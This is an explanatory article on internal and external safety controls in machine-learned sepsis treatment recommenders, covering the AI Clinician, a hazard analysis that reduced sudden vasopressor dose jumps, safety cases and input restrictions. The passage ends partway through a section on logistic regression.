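# Internal and external safety controls in machine-learned treatment recommendation systems

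## Where a safety control can sit in a treatment recommendation system

A treatment recommender is a machine-learned system that recommends a treatment or dose for a particular patient. Developers train it on records of past patients, which show each patient's condition, treatment and outcome. It is a type of clinical decision support, which is software that helps clinicians make choices about care. Other types report only a finding, such as a probable fracture on an X-ray, but a treatment recommender proposes an action, so its mistakes can lead to a wrong dose.

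A safety control is any measure that makes a mistaken treatment recommendation less likely or stops it before it does harm. Developers can build a control into the model, for instance by changing what they train the model to achieve, or place it outside the model, as a check on the data going in or the doses coming out. Vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, and insulin, which lowers blood glucose, suit a comparison of these approaches because staff adjust both repeatedly and both can harm a patient when the dose is too high or too low.

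### From patient record to drug infusion

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. The international treatment guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), reports about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure falls, and the organs receive too little blood. Clinicians first give fluid through a vein to refill the circulation. The review *Sepsis* summarises current guidance as at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight within three hours, or about two litres for a 70 kg person. If blood pressure stays low, clinicians add a vasopressor, usually norepinephrine, which narrows the arteries and, as *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* explains, pushes blood pooled in the veins back towards the heart. The usual first target is a mean arterial pressure (MAP, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat)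 of about 65 mmHg.

A patient has septic shock when fluid alone cannot maintain their blood pressure. More than 40 percent of such patients die in hospital, according to Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) in *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Nobody has settled how much fluid and vasopressor a given patient needs, so Komorowski, Celi and colleagues looked for an answer in hospital records. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) describes their system, the AI Clinician.

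If a hospital connected a system of this design to its live records and a patient with septic shock had a MAP of 58, a recommendation would go through the following steps.

1. Monitors, laboratory machines and nurses fill the patient's record with readings. A control can reject an impossible or outdated reading before it reaches the model.
2. Software condenses the last four hours into 48 features. It averages the heart rate, adds up the urine output, caps extreme values at plausible limits and carries older readings forward to fill gaps. The choice of features is itself a place for a control, because a model cannot respond to anything missing from its inputs.
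3. Software assigns the patient to one of 750 states, each a group of similar moments in the records of past patients. A control can measure how far this patient lies from the centre of the group and withhold advice if the distance is too great.
4. The policy, which is the rule a model has learned for choosing a treatment in each state, gives a combination of fluid and vasopressor. Developers control this step in advance, by removing treatments from the menu or changing the training objective.
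5. The system converts the combination into a dose. Here a shield can act, meaning a control that blocks, discourages or replaces an unsafe recommendation before anyone carries it out.
6. A clinician accepts, changes or ignores the advice.
7. A nurse sets the infusion pump, whose own software can refuse a rate above a fixed limit.
8. The patient's blood pressure responds within minutes. An alarm on the monitor can reveal a bad dose, and four hours after the last recommendation the cycle starts again.

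The original AI Clinician was never used at the bedside. Its developers tested it only on past records, and in a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) called it a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses. Most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment in sepsis was still retrospective in 2026, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*.

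### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

In reinforcement learning, a model learns which actions lead to the highest total reward over time. A chess program can learn this way by playing millions of games against itself, but researchers can't let a program try out doses on sick people. Komorowski and colleagues instead used treatment that clinicians had already given in 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital.

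The researchers divided each record into four-hour decision steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. A clustering algorithm used the 48 features at each step to assign it to one of the 750 states. The researchers divided fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each (none and four bands of increasing dose), which gives 25 possible actions. The bands are broad, with the top ones covering every vasopressor dose above 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute and every fluid dose above 530 mL in four hours. The system recommends the median dose of the chosen band.

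Then they counted. For each state and action, the records show how often patients moved into each of the other states by the next step, and these frequencies serve as estimates of the probabilities, written *T*. The reward came only at the end of a patient's record: +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission, −100 if not. Every action in every state then has a value *Q*, the total reward to expect after that action if the best available action follows at each later step:

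$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\Big[R(s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here *s* is the present state, *a* the action, *s′* a possible next state, *a′* an action available there, and *R* the reward for arriving in it. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. At the chosen setting of 0.99 it has little effect, because a reward keeps more than four fifths of its weight after 18 steps, the full 72 hours. Ignoring γ, a dose after which 80 percent of patients survive has a value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. The policy picks the action with the highest *Q* in each state.

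This reward covers only survival. It has no term that penalises a huge vasopressor dose at a high blood pressure, so the model can learn that such a dose is dangerous only if enough patients in the records died after one. Critics had suggested a reward tied to blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets in sepsis, and that treatments which improve short-term readings can worsen long-term survival. This is a fair defence of the objective, but the safety of any single dose still depends on statistics from the records. Another weakness is that the policy depends only on the current state, so, as Habli and colleagues pointed out, it could recommend sudden jumps in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice.

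The researchers included one safety control. They excluded any transition that appeared fewer than five times in the training records, which confined the policy to treatments that clinicians had used with some regularity. The system could still recommend unusual treatments. In 237 of the 750 states, at most 5 percent of clinicians had chosen the action it came to recommend.

### Internal and external controls

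An internal control changes the model's inputs, permitted treatments or training objective. An external control leaves the model unchanged and checks what goes into it or what comes out. The AI Clinician excludes rare transitions, which is an internal control. A plausibility check on blood pressure readings, a shield, a limit in the pump and a clinician's final decision are external controls.

A quick way to classify a control is to imagine switching it off after training. The control is internal if the model's own recommendations still differ from those of a model trained without it. It is external if switching it off changes only the recommendations that reach the patient. Most controls are easy to classify this way, but two cases are harder.

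Developers can apply a list of forbidden actions both in training and in use. In training, the list also changes the values of permitted actions, because an action's value depends on what the policy can do later. In an invented example, a patient's blood pressure is drifting down, and the choice is between waiting and giving a low dose of vasopressor now. The low dose now has a value of 60. If the patient waits, the maximum dose at the next step has a value of 70, and every other dose has a value of 30. A model trained without the list gives waiting a value of 70 and recommends it, while a model trained with the maximum dose forbidden gives waiting a value of 30 and recommends the low dose now. If the list is applied only at the bedside, as a filter on the output of the model trained without it, the model recommends waiting, the filter then blocks the maximum dose, and the patient is left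 with a value of 30 instead of the 60 available from the low dose.

The same list therefore works as an internal control in training and an external control in use. When the system works as intended, the bedside copy rarely changes a recommendation, because the trained policy already avoids the forbidden actions. The bedside copy matters more when the training copy is missing or less precise. For example, a software update may drop the list from training, or the training copy may apply to whole states while the bedside copy uses the patient's actual blood pressure. A group of patients with a typical MAP of 85 can include someone at 97, and a rule against maximum vasopressor above 95 will protect that person only if it uses the individual reading. An error in the list, such as a wrong threshold, affects both copies, so a safety argument should not count them as independent layers.

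A learned classifier, sometimes called a guardian, judges whether a dose is unsafe for a given patient. Developers could run it at the bedside as a shield, an external control that checks each recommendation. If they use it only to generate penalties during training, it is an internal control. The difference matters most under distribution shift, when the patients or conditions in use differ from those in training. A policy trained with these penalties must then rely on what it learned from familiar patients, because no classifier is running to check its recommendations for unfamiliar ones.

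Controls on inputs can also be internal or external. Removing a feature and retraining the model is an internal control, while rejecting a faulty reading before it enters a finished model is an external one.

### What the medical-device standard settles and what it leaves open

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks three kinds of safety measure, which BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* illustrates with ordinary hardware. The preferred option is a design in which the hazardous situation cannot occur, such as electrical equipment whose live parts nobody can touch. Where that is impossible, manufacturers add protective measures, such as barriers and alarms. Where those fall short, they give users warnings, instructions and training. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council*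 (2017) imposes the same order by law.

The standard ranks measures by how completely they remove a hazard from the device, and the model is only one part of the device, so the ranking does not favour internal controls as such. A pump that cannot deliver more than a set rate rules out infusions above that rate, although the limit sits outside the model. A penalty in training makes unsafe recommendations less likely but does not rule them out. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, retrained the AI Clinician with penalties for decisions they had defined as unsafe, and the new version recommended fewer of them but still recommended some. By the standard's test, that penalty is therefore further from inherently safe design than the pump limit is.

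A deeper difficulty is that safe design requires someone to state what the device must never do. This is simple for a live electrical part, but in sepsis, Festor and colleagues had neither an expert consensus from which to derive safety limits nor a good simulator in which to explore them without risk to patients. Even the target blood pressure varies with age. The default is 65 mmHg, but the 2026 sepsis guidelines suggest 60 to 65 for adults aged 65 and older, according to *The Implementation Gap in Early Septic Shock Resuscitation*. A rule against leaving "low" pressure untreated would therefore need different thresholds for different patients.

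Habli and colleagues argued more broadly that developers could not fully specify their clinical intentions for a system like the AI Clinician. The record leaves out things a clinician can see at the bedside, so the software may recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded with it. The model also treats a wildly abnormal blood result as data, whereas a clinician may disregard it as a probable laboratory error. Habli and colleagues contrasted this with the software in infusion pumps and pacemakers, whose functions engineers define tightly to keep its behaviour predictable.

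The AI Clinician's whole policy fits in a table of 750 rows, so an inspector could read what the system recommends in every state. The inspector still could not tell from the table whether each dose is safe for every patient the software might place in that state. Each row covers many patients who are alike across 48 features taken together but may differ in the one that makes a dose dangerous. Recommenders that use neural networks instead of a table do not allow even this row-by-row inspection.

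Recent guidance has not closed the gap. In June 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) published a technical specification on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, but it adds no processes or requirements to the standard. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) praises the specification's table of hazards and possible controls but notes that the specification assumes a model with bounded outputs, a definable correct answer and testable acceptance criteria. A sepsis dose recommender meets the first condition because it has only 25 possible outputs. The second is harder to meet because a patient's record shows what happened after the dose the clinicians chose, but not what would have happened after the other 24.

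### Safety by design against the independent check

The argument for building safety into the model starts from engineering practice. Festor and colleagues wrote that safety assurance should not be "a post hoc bolt-on activity", and wanted developers to use methods from safety-critical engineering in the design itself. There is also a mathematical reason when a system plans a sequence of doses. As the example of the forbidden maximum dose shows, a model trained under a restriction can choose earlier doses that make the forbidden one unnecessary. A shield does not plan ahead. It can block a bad dose, but someone must still decide what to give instead, and giving nothing may be the worst choice for a patient with falling blood pressure. ISO 14971 covers this kind of problem in general terms by requiring manufacturers to check that a control does not introduce new risks.

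The argument for an outside check is that people can understand it without understanding the model. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* (Angehrn, Haldna and colleagues, 2020) describes an insulin pump that fits a straight line to recent readings from a glucose sensor and projects it 30 minutes ahead. If the projected value is below 80 mg/dL, or the current one is below 70, the pump suspends insulin until glucose begins to rise, for at most two hours in any two and a half. The rule doesn't depend on how the dose was chosen, and an engineer can work through all of it on paper. In a six-week randomised crossover study by the manufacturer, the feature cut the number of readings below 70 mg/dL by 31 percent compared with the same pump without automatic suspension, and high readings became no more frequent. Developers can also change such a rule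 without retraining a model, which is useful if Habli and colleagues are right that safety cannot be fully resolved before a system is in use.

The pump study compared automatic suspension with no automatic suspension, so it does not show that an external control works better than an internal one. Its setting also favours simple checks, because pausing insulin for an hour is usually a tolerable response to a false alarm, whereas pausing norepinephrine in a patient with septic shock can cause an emergency. An external control that is independent of the model may still depend on the same data. If a blood pressure sensor reads 20 mmHg too high, a recommender that relies on it will propose a dose that is too low, and a shield that relies on the same sensor will accept that dose.

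## How a hazard analysis changed a sepsis model's vasopressor advice

Habli and colleagues warned that a model working only from a patient's current state could recommend sudden jumps in vasopressor dose, but they did not count how often this happened. Two of them, Ibrahim Habli and Tom Lawton, later worked with Yan Jia and others to measure the jumps in one sepsis model and retrain it to recommend fewer, as reported in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020). *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) placed the same experiment within a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could harm people and the causes of each.

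Tested on the records of 2,160 patients, the original model recommended at least one very large dose change for 35 percent of them. The retrained model did so for 8 percent, and the patients' own clinicians had made such a change for 3 percent.

### Five guidewords and six hazards

Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, developed the method behind the analysis, called Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD). It adapts a technique from the chemical industry, in which engineers follow the flow of material through a plant and ask how it could depart from the plan at each point. SHARD applies the same questions to flows of information. Jia (2021), in *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, a doctoral thesis that includes the sepsis study, defines the five guidewords that prompt these questions:

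- Omission: nothing arrives when something should.
- Commission: something arrives when nothing should.
- Early: it arrives sooner than intended.
- Late: it arrives later than intended.
- Incorrect: the information is wrong.

Jia and colleagues described sepsis treatment as a sequence of activities, because analysts need a description of the work before they can apply the guidewords. A doctor chooses initial doses of fluid and vasopressor, software shows the model's recommendation, the doctor makes a final decision, and a nurse gives the drugs. Most advisory systems show their advice first. Jia and colleagues put the doctor's initial choice first so that later trials could compare doctors' decisions before and after the advice and detect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny.

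Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant then applied the guidewords to vasopressor treatment and identified six hazards.

| Guideword | Hazard |
|---|---|
| Omission | The patient receives no vasopressor |
| Commission | The patient receives a vasopressor unnecessarily |
| Incorrect | The patient receives the wrong vasopressor |
| Incorrect | The patient receives the wrong dose |
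| Incorrect | The dose changes suddenly from one step to the next |
| Late | The patient receives the vasopressor after a delay |

The team identified no hazard under "early", because researchers still disagree about whether starting vasopressors sooner helps patients. This leaves a gap in the analysis, because the original model may have recommended starting the drug earlier than clinicians would have in some cases. It recommended a vasopressor 38 percent of the time, while clinicians gave one 15 percent of the time.

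A wrong dose and a sudden change in dose are separate hazards because the same dose can be reasonable for a patient already receiving close to that amount and dangerous for one receiving none. A sharp fall in dose can cause very low blood pressure, a stroke, kidney failure or a heart attack. A sharp rise can cause very high blood pressure, an abnormal heart rhythm, a stroke or fluid in the lungs. Norepinephrine has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so these effects can follow quickly. Jia and colleagues analysed all six hazards but developed a full safety argument only for sudden changes.

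### Nineteen causes of a sudden change

SHARD works backwards from the hazard, so the team started with the last activity, the nurse giving the drug, and asked what could go wrong there. They then asked what faulty instruction the doctor might give the nurse, what faulty advice the model might give the doctor, and what faulty data the model might receive. A failure can change type along the way. For example, forgetting to add the drug to a new infusion bag is an omission, but the patient experiences it as a sudden fall in dose.

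The team listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change. The table groups them by where they arise and adds the kind of control that could address each group.

| Where the cause arises | Causes | Suitable controls |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the drug (1–6) | Kinked line; pump fault; line disconnected from the patient; drug missing from the bag; nurse prepares the wrong dose; nurse adjusts the dose wrongly | External: pump alarms, checks on new bags, training |
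| The doctor's decision (7–9) | Doctor does not check the current dose; doctor's own first choice contains a jump; doctor accepts a jump from the model | External: a clear display of the current dose, nurses who query an odd instruction |
| The model (10–14) | Inputs that describe the patient too poorly; a coarse reward; an unsuitable loss function; badly tuned settings; unsuitable training data | Internal: changes to the model, followed by retraining |
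| Data entering the model (15–19) | Corrupted data; another patient's data; wrong values, such as a reading in the wrong units; another patient's test results; incorrect test results | External: checks on identity, units and plausibility |

Only five of the 19 causes lie in the model, and retraining it cannot fix a kinked line or a broken pump. The list gives no likelihoods, so this count doesn't show how much of the risk comes from the model. A nurse may prepare a wrong dose once in thousands of infusions, while a badly trained model could recommend a jump in dose every day.

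The groups also overlap. A doctor can accept a jump only if the model recommends one, so better training also reduces a cause that arises in the doctor's decision. Controls on data need more than a range check, since a blood pressure reading from the wrong patient may still be plausible. An external cap on dose changes could stop many jumps that start with bad data or bad training, but not one caused by a line that comes loose afterwards.

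### From requirements to a first test

Jia and colleagues turned the five causes within the model into safety requirements. The main requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be "close to clinician practice". The five supporting requirements were sufficient inputs, an appropriate reward, a loss function that penalises hazardous behaviour, well-tuned settings and a patient group chosen by recognised sepsis criteria.

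They applied these to a model adapted from the one in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017). It has the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor and the same four-hour decision steps as the AI Clinician, but a neural network estimates the value *Q* of each combination directly from the patient's measurements, without first sorting patients into 750 states.

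Training rewarded the model with +15 if a patient was alive after 90 days and −15 if not. Raghu and colleagues had used deaths in hospital, but Jia and colleagues pointed out that some patients who are unlikely to survive choose to go home. A smaller reward followed each decision step:

$$r=C_0\,\mathbb{1}[\text{SOFA unchanged and above }0]+C_1\,\Delta\text{SOFA}+C_2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

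SOFA is a score for organ failure, and blood lactate tends to rise when organs receive too little blood. Δ is the change since the last step, 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the constants *C* set the weight of each term. The tanh function limits the influence of very large changes in lactate. Like the AI Clinician's reward, this reward has no term for the size of changes in vasopressor dose.

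The researchers then found each test patient's largest change between consecutive vasopressor doses and counted it as sudden if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the unit for all vasopressor doses below. This is a very large change, since doctors usually consider a total norepinephrine dose above 0.5 high and rarely go above 1.0. Clinicians had made sudden changes for 60 patients, while the original model recommended them for 756 patients.

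The researchers reported that the original model already satisfied the five supporting requirements. Those requirements use words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate", which are loose enough for a model to pass while recommending a dangerous dose jump for a third of patients. Other common checks also missed the problem, and only a direct count of dose jumps revealed it. In Jia and colleagues' 2020 analysis, deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the original model's recommendations, and the model's estimated performance was better than the clinicians'.

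SHARD may not have been needed to find this hazard. The 2020 paper contains the same counts and the same remedy but no guideword analysis, and Habli and Lawton already knew about the problem. The study is therefore weak evidence that SHARD reveals hazards an experienced clinician would miss. SHARD's more obvious benefit is the list of causes outside the model, which the 2020 experiment alone would not have produced.

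### Why the model needs the previous dose

Suppose two patients have the same blood pressure, heart rate and laboratory results, but one is receiving no vasopressor and the other is receiving 0.786. If the model's inputs leave out the current dose, the model can't distinguish the patients and must recommend the same dose for both. Recommending 0.786 would suddenly increase the first patient's dose, while recommending zero would abruptly withdraw the drug from the second.

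Choosing a dose in between only divides the problem. If the patients' previous doses are *d*₁ and *d*₂ and the model recommends *r* to both, then

$$|r-d_1|+|r-d_2|\geq|d_1-d_2|$$

At least one patient's dose must therefore change by half the gap between them or more, which is 0.393 in this example. Changing the reward or the loss function cannot remove this limit, because the model has no information to tell the patients apart.

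The original model had some information about the vasopressor doses a patient had been receiving. Jia's thesis lists the model's 47 inputs, which include the maximum vasopressor dose over four hours. This maximum is often a fair guide to recent treatment, but it can mislead. A patient whose infusion fell from 0.8 to zero during those four hours would still have a maximum of 0.8. Missing information probably explains only some of the model's jumps in recommended dose, because its training also did not directly favor small changes over large ones.

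### The new input and the penalty

Jia and colleagues made two changes to address these weaknesses. First, they added the relative change from the previous vasopressor dose as an input. This change alone does not reveal the dose, because a change of zero fits both a patient on no vasopressor and a patient on a steady high dose. Together with the maximum dose, which was already an input, it can show whether the dose has been rising, falling or holding steady.

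Second, they added a penalty to the loss function, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_{\text{target}}-Q(s,a;\theta))^2\big]+\lambda_1\max(|Q(s,a;\theta)|-Q_{\text{thresh}},0)+\lambda_2\max(|V_{\text{change}}|-0.75,0)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The three parts of the formula do different jobs:

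- The squared difference trains the network to estimate values accurately. Its target is the reward from the current step plus the estimated value of what follows.
- The λ₁ term, which Raghu and colleagues had already used, discourages value estimates above 20 or below −20. Estimates outside that range make little sense when the final reward is only +15 or −15.
- The λ₂ term is the new penalty. *V*<sub>change</sub> is the vasopressor dose the model recommends minus the dose in the previous step.

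The penalty is zero for any change up to 0.75 and then grows with the excess. If a recommendation goes from no vasopressor to 0.786, the excess is 0.036, and the training loss rises by 0.036 × λ₂. The researchers do not report the value of λ₂, which sets the penalty's weight relative to the other two terms in the loss. Festor and colleagues later used penalties in a similar way when they retrained the AI Clinician.

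The network cannot learn from the penalty as written. During training, software calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. The recommended dose does not respond to tiny changes, because it is whichever dose has the highest value. If the top dose has a value of 9.0 and the next best has 8.5, lowering the first value to 8.99 changes neither the recommendation nor the penalty. The software therefore finds no small adjustment that would reduce the penalty.

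Developers can get around this by applying the penalty to the value of the offending dose, which lowers that value until another dose has a higher one. They can also replace the recommended dose in the formula with an average of all the doses, weighted by their values, which does shift with each small adjustment. Jia and colleagues describe their term as penalising the *Q*-values, which suggests the first method, but they do not explain this step in either paper. They released their code, so other researchers can check what it does.

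Jia and colleagues introduced the new input and the penalty together, and did not report a model with only one of them in 2020 or 2021. If the code follows the formula literally, the penalty did nothing, and the improvement came from the new input or from chance differences between training runs. If the penalty did work, it may have produced most of the improvement, because the original inputs already included a rough measure of the recent dose. To separate the effects, researchers would need to train models with neither change, each change alone, and both together, several times each.

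### How much safer the recommendations became

The two papers allow a comparison of the modified model with the original one and with the clinicians.

| Measure | Clinicians | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a dose change above 0.75 | 60 (3%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (8%) |
| Share of time with a vasopressor given or recommended | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated total reward | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

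The number of patients with a sudden change fell by 77.5 percent. The researchers concluded that the modified model met the main requirement, but its rate was still nearly three times the clinicians'. The requirement, "close to clinician practice", had no numerical limit, so nobody could say in advance what result would count as a failure. A limit of, for example, 1.5 times the clinicians' rate would have made it a stricter test.

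Matching the clinicians' rate of sharp dose increases would not be enough to show that the model is safe, because the rate does not show which patients the model recommended them for. A sharp increase may be justified when a patient's blood pressure collapses, but it could harm a patient who does not need it.

The limit of 0.75 also catches very few of the possible jumps. Like the AI Clinician, the model can recommend only the median of each dose band: 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 or 0.786. The table shows the increase from each lower dose to the highest.

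| Previous dose | Increase to 0.786 | Above the limit of 0.75? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.786 | Yes |
| 0.04 | 0.746 | No |
| 0.135 | 0.651 | No |
| 0.27 | 0.516 | No |

Only a change between no vasopressor and the highest dose counts as sudden, and it exceeds the limit by 0.036. An increase from 0.04 to 0.786 multiplies the dose almost 20 times but falls 0.004 below the limit. The modified model could therefore reduce the number of sudden changes by recommending 0.04 first and 0.786 four hours later. Jia and colleagues plotted the largest change for each patient and described the new recommendations as "much smoother", but they did not report how many changes fell just below the limit. A limit of 0.5 would have classed all four increases in the table as sudden.

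The coarse choice of doses also causes sudden changes, although it is not among the 19 listed causes. The only dose above 0.27 that the model can recommend is 0.786, even when a smaller increase would be better. Changing the inputs or adding a penalty can make the model recommend the top dose less often, but neither lets it recommend an intermediate dose such as 0.4. Guidewords prompt people to look for causes, but the resulting list can still omit causes that nobody thinks of.

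The comparison with clinicians is also limited because the records hold only one vasopressor value per four-hour step. A nurse who raised norepinephrine gradually could have the same recorded values as one who went straight to the highest dose. Some of the clinicians' 60 sudden changes may therefore have been gradual, in which case the comparison understates how far the model is from safe practice. Nurses might also carry out the model's recommendation gradually, which would make it less dangerous than it looks. The count doesn't measure how often patients would experience an abrupt change.

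It is also unclear which previous dose the researchers used to count the model's jumps. The penalty compares the model's recommendation with the dose in the previous step, which in hospital records is the clinician's dose. The count could have used that dose or the model's own previous recommendation. Suppose the model recommends 0.786 but the clinician gives nothing, and the model recommends nothing at the next step. The second recommendation matches what the patient received but differs from the first recommendation by 0.786. If doctors make the final decision, the safety question is how far each recommendation is from the dose the patient is receiving.

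Part of the reduction in sudden changes may reflect less use of the drug. The modified model recommended a vasopressor 24 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the original, so it had fewer occasions to start or stop one. Lower use alone is unlikely to explain the reduction, because sudden changes fell by more than three quarters while vasopressor use fell by just over a third. A fairer comparison would also report how many sudden changes each model recommended per hundred steps with a vasopressor.

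Retraining made the model safer but seems to have reduced the total reward it would earn. The researchers estimated this reward with off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to assess a policy without trying it on patients. They built a simulation of how patients' conditions change and estimated the reward each policy would earn in it. The original model scored 3.74 points above the clinicians and the modified model 0.91 above them, so retraining removed about three quarters of the apparent advantage.

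That loss may not be real. Clinicians rarely moved patients between no vasopressor and the highest dose, so the records contain little evidence about the effects of doing so. The original model often recommended such moves, and its high score may partly reflect simulation errors where data were scarce. Jia and colleagues gave no margin of error for any score. They preferred the modified model because it avoided a known danger, which is reasonable when the original model's estimated benefit is so uncertain.

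### Bow-tie diagrams and the safety case

Most of the 19 causes lie outside the model, so Jia and colleagues used bow-tie diagrams to show how the model's new controls fitted with those already in the hospital. The knot in the middle of a bow-tie diagram is the event to be prevented. Lines lead into it from possible causes on the left and out of it to possible consequences on the right. Barriers across the lines on the left make the event less likely, and barriers on the right reduce the harm if it happens.

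The researchers drew two linked diagrams. In the first, the event is the model recommending a sharp change in dose. The causes are the five faults within the model, and the barriers are design choices, preparation of the training data and evaluation. The new penalty is one of this diagram's three controls against an unsuitable loss function.

The main event in the second diagram is a patient receiving a sudden change in dose. One possible cause is a kinked line, with the infusion pump's alarm as a barrier. Another is a sharp change recommended by the model, which is the main event of the first diagram. The doctor makes the final decision and a nurse can refer back to the doctor, so either can still stop the dose from reaching the patient. Together, the diagrams show where an internal control has to work and which external controls remain if it fails.

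Unlike the other barriers, evaluation does not change the model or its recommendations. Counting dose jumps protects patients only if someone acts on a bad result, as the researchers did when they found sudden dose changes for 35 percent of patients.

The diagrams feed into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The National Health Service in England requires one for health IT systems. Jia and colleagues arranged theirs as a tree of claims:

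1. The main claim is that the risk of giving fluid and vasopressors in sepsis treatment is controlled. The researchers chose "controlled" because nobody can eliminate the risk.
2. This claim divides into one about fluid and one about vasopressors.
3. The vasopressor claim divides into one about sudden dose changes and one about the other hazards.
4. The claim about sudden changes depends on the barriers being diverse and effective. Those barriers are clinicians and their training, the infusion pump, the model's design, its training data, its evaluation and its interpretability, meaning how well people can understand its recommendations.

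Every branch should end in evidence. The researchers used the notation's symbol for undeveloped branches to mark those for fluid and for the other five vasopressor hazards. A regulator can therefore see at once that the main claim does not yet follow, which would be much harder to find in a long written report.

The branch for sudden changes is more complete, but its evidence is uneven. Jia and colleagues measured how often the model recommended a jump but not how often pump alarms catch a fault or doctors reject a dangerous recommendation. The barriers may also be less diverse than they appear. A doctor affected by automation bias is more likely to accept a jump because the model recommended it, so the doctor's check is not fully independent of the model.

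As evidence that the modified model is interpretable, the researchers trained simpler models to predict whether the clinicians and the modified model would use a vasopressor, then ranked the patient variables by how much they contributed to the predictions. The SOFA score came first for both, and mean blood pressure was also important, which makes clinical sense. Because the simpler models did not predict doses, the rankings cannot explain why the modified model recommends a dose of 0.786 instead of 0.04, and they give a doctor little help in judging whether such a jump is justified for a particular patient.

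Jia's thesis discusses a broader criticism by Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher, who argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias because their writers look for evidence that supports their claims and may overlook evidence against them. Jia accepts this danger but sees it as a reason to write better safety cases. The modified model's 8 percent rate shows how the problem can arise. It is good evidence that retraining reduced sudden changes, but the safety case also uses it as evidence that the model is close to clinicians, whose rate was 3 percent.

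In the 2021 paper, the counts of dose jumps supported a general claim about evaluation. In the later thesis, Jia placed them directly under the requirement that sudden dose changes be close to clinician practice, which makes it easier for a reviewer to compare the figures with the requirement and disagree that it is met.

Jia cautioned that the sepsis study alone could not show whether the approach would work elsewhere. Ozturk (2026), whose supervisors included Habli and Lawton, has since combined SHARD, bow-tie diagrams and a safety case in developing a model for heart attacks related to type 2 diabetes. The safety case also guided technical choices in that project, including how to train the model when one outcome is much rarer than the other. This suggests the approach is useful beyond vasopressor dosing, although a test by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence.

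## Restricting the model's inputs and the treatments it may recommend

Jia and colleagues made their sepsis model safer partly by adding an input, the recent change in vasopressor dose. Developers can also remove inputs, fix the direction in which an input may move a prediction, or shorten the list of treatments the model may recommend. None of these changes requires a penalty in training. A model can't use a reading it never receives or recommend a dose that isn't on its list, so these restrictions hold even for patients unlike any in the records. Their weakness is that they also hold for patients who need an exception.

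### Inputs that record what clinicians suspect

A hospital record reflects the staff's decisions as well as the patient's condition. A lactate result shows the level of lactate in the patient's blood, and the order for the test is a sign that a clinician was worried. A missing result can also be informative. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model to predict deaths from pneumonia. When staff had not measured blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, the records usually held a zero. The model treated the zero as a sign of low risk, probably because doctors skip the test in patients who look well.

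Such clues depend on local habits. In 2021, a team led from Harvard tested how well they apply across patient groups by training models on one group and evaluating them on others. The models predicted whether a patient would start a vasopressor between 1 and 12 hours later. The table shows the three groups, and its last three columns are calculated from the team's counts.

| Patients | Stays | Received a vasopressor | Had a lactate test in the first 24 hours | Vasopressor rate with the test | Vasopressor rate without it |
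|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston intensive care | 12,999 | 11.5% | 66% | 15% | 5% |
| Memphis intensive care | 2,137 | 12.4% | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| Memphis general wards | 59,750 | 0.9% | 1% | 8% | 0.8% |

On the Memphis wards, patients with a lactate test were ten times as likely to receive a vasopressor as those without one, but in Memphis intensive care they were only twice as likely. Some tests may have followed the drug, but a model that learns the tenfold difference from the wards will give too much weight to a lactate test order elsewhere.

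The researchers used logistic regression, which adds up a contribution from each input:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta\cdot x+\gamma\cdot m$$

Here *p* is the probability that the patient will start a vasopressor. The physiological inputs *x* are age, 30 vital signs and laboratory results, and the squares of all these. The 35 indicators *m* record whether staff had taken particular measurements in the past hour, in the past eight hours or at all. Training sets the weights β and γ.

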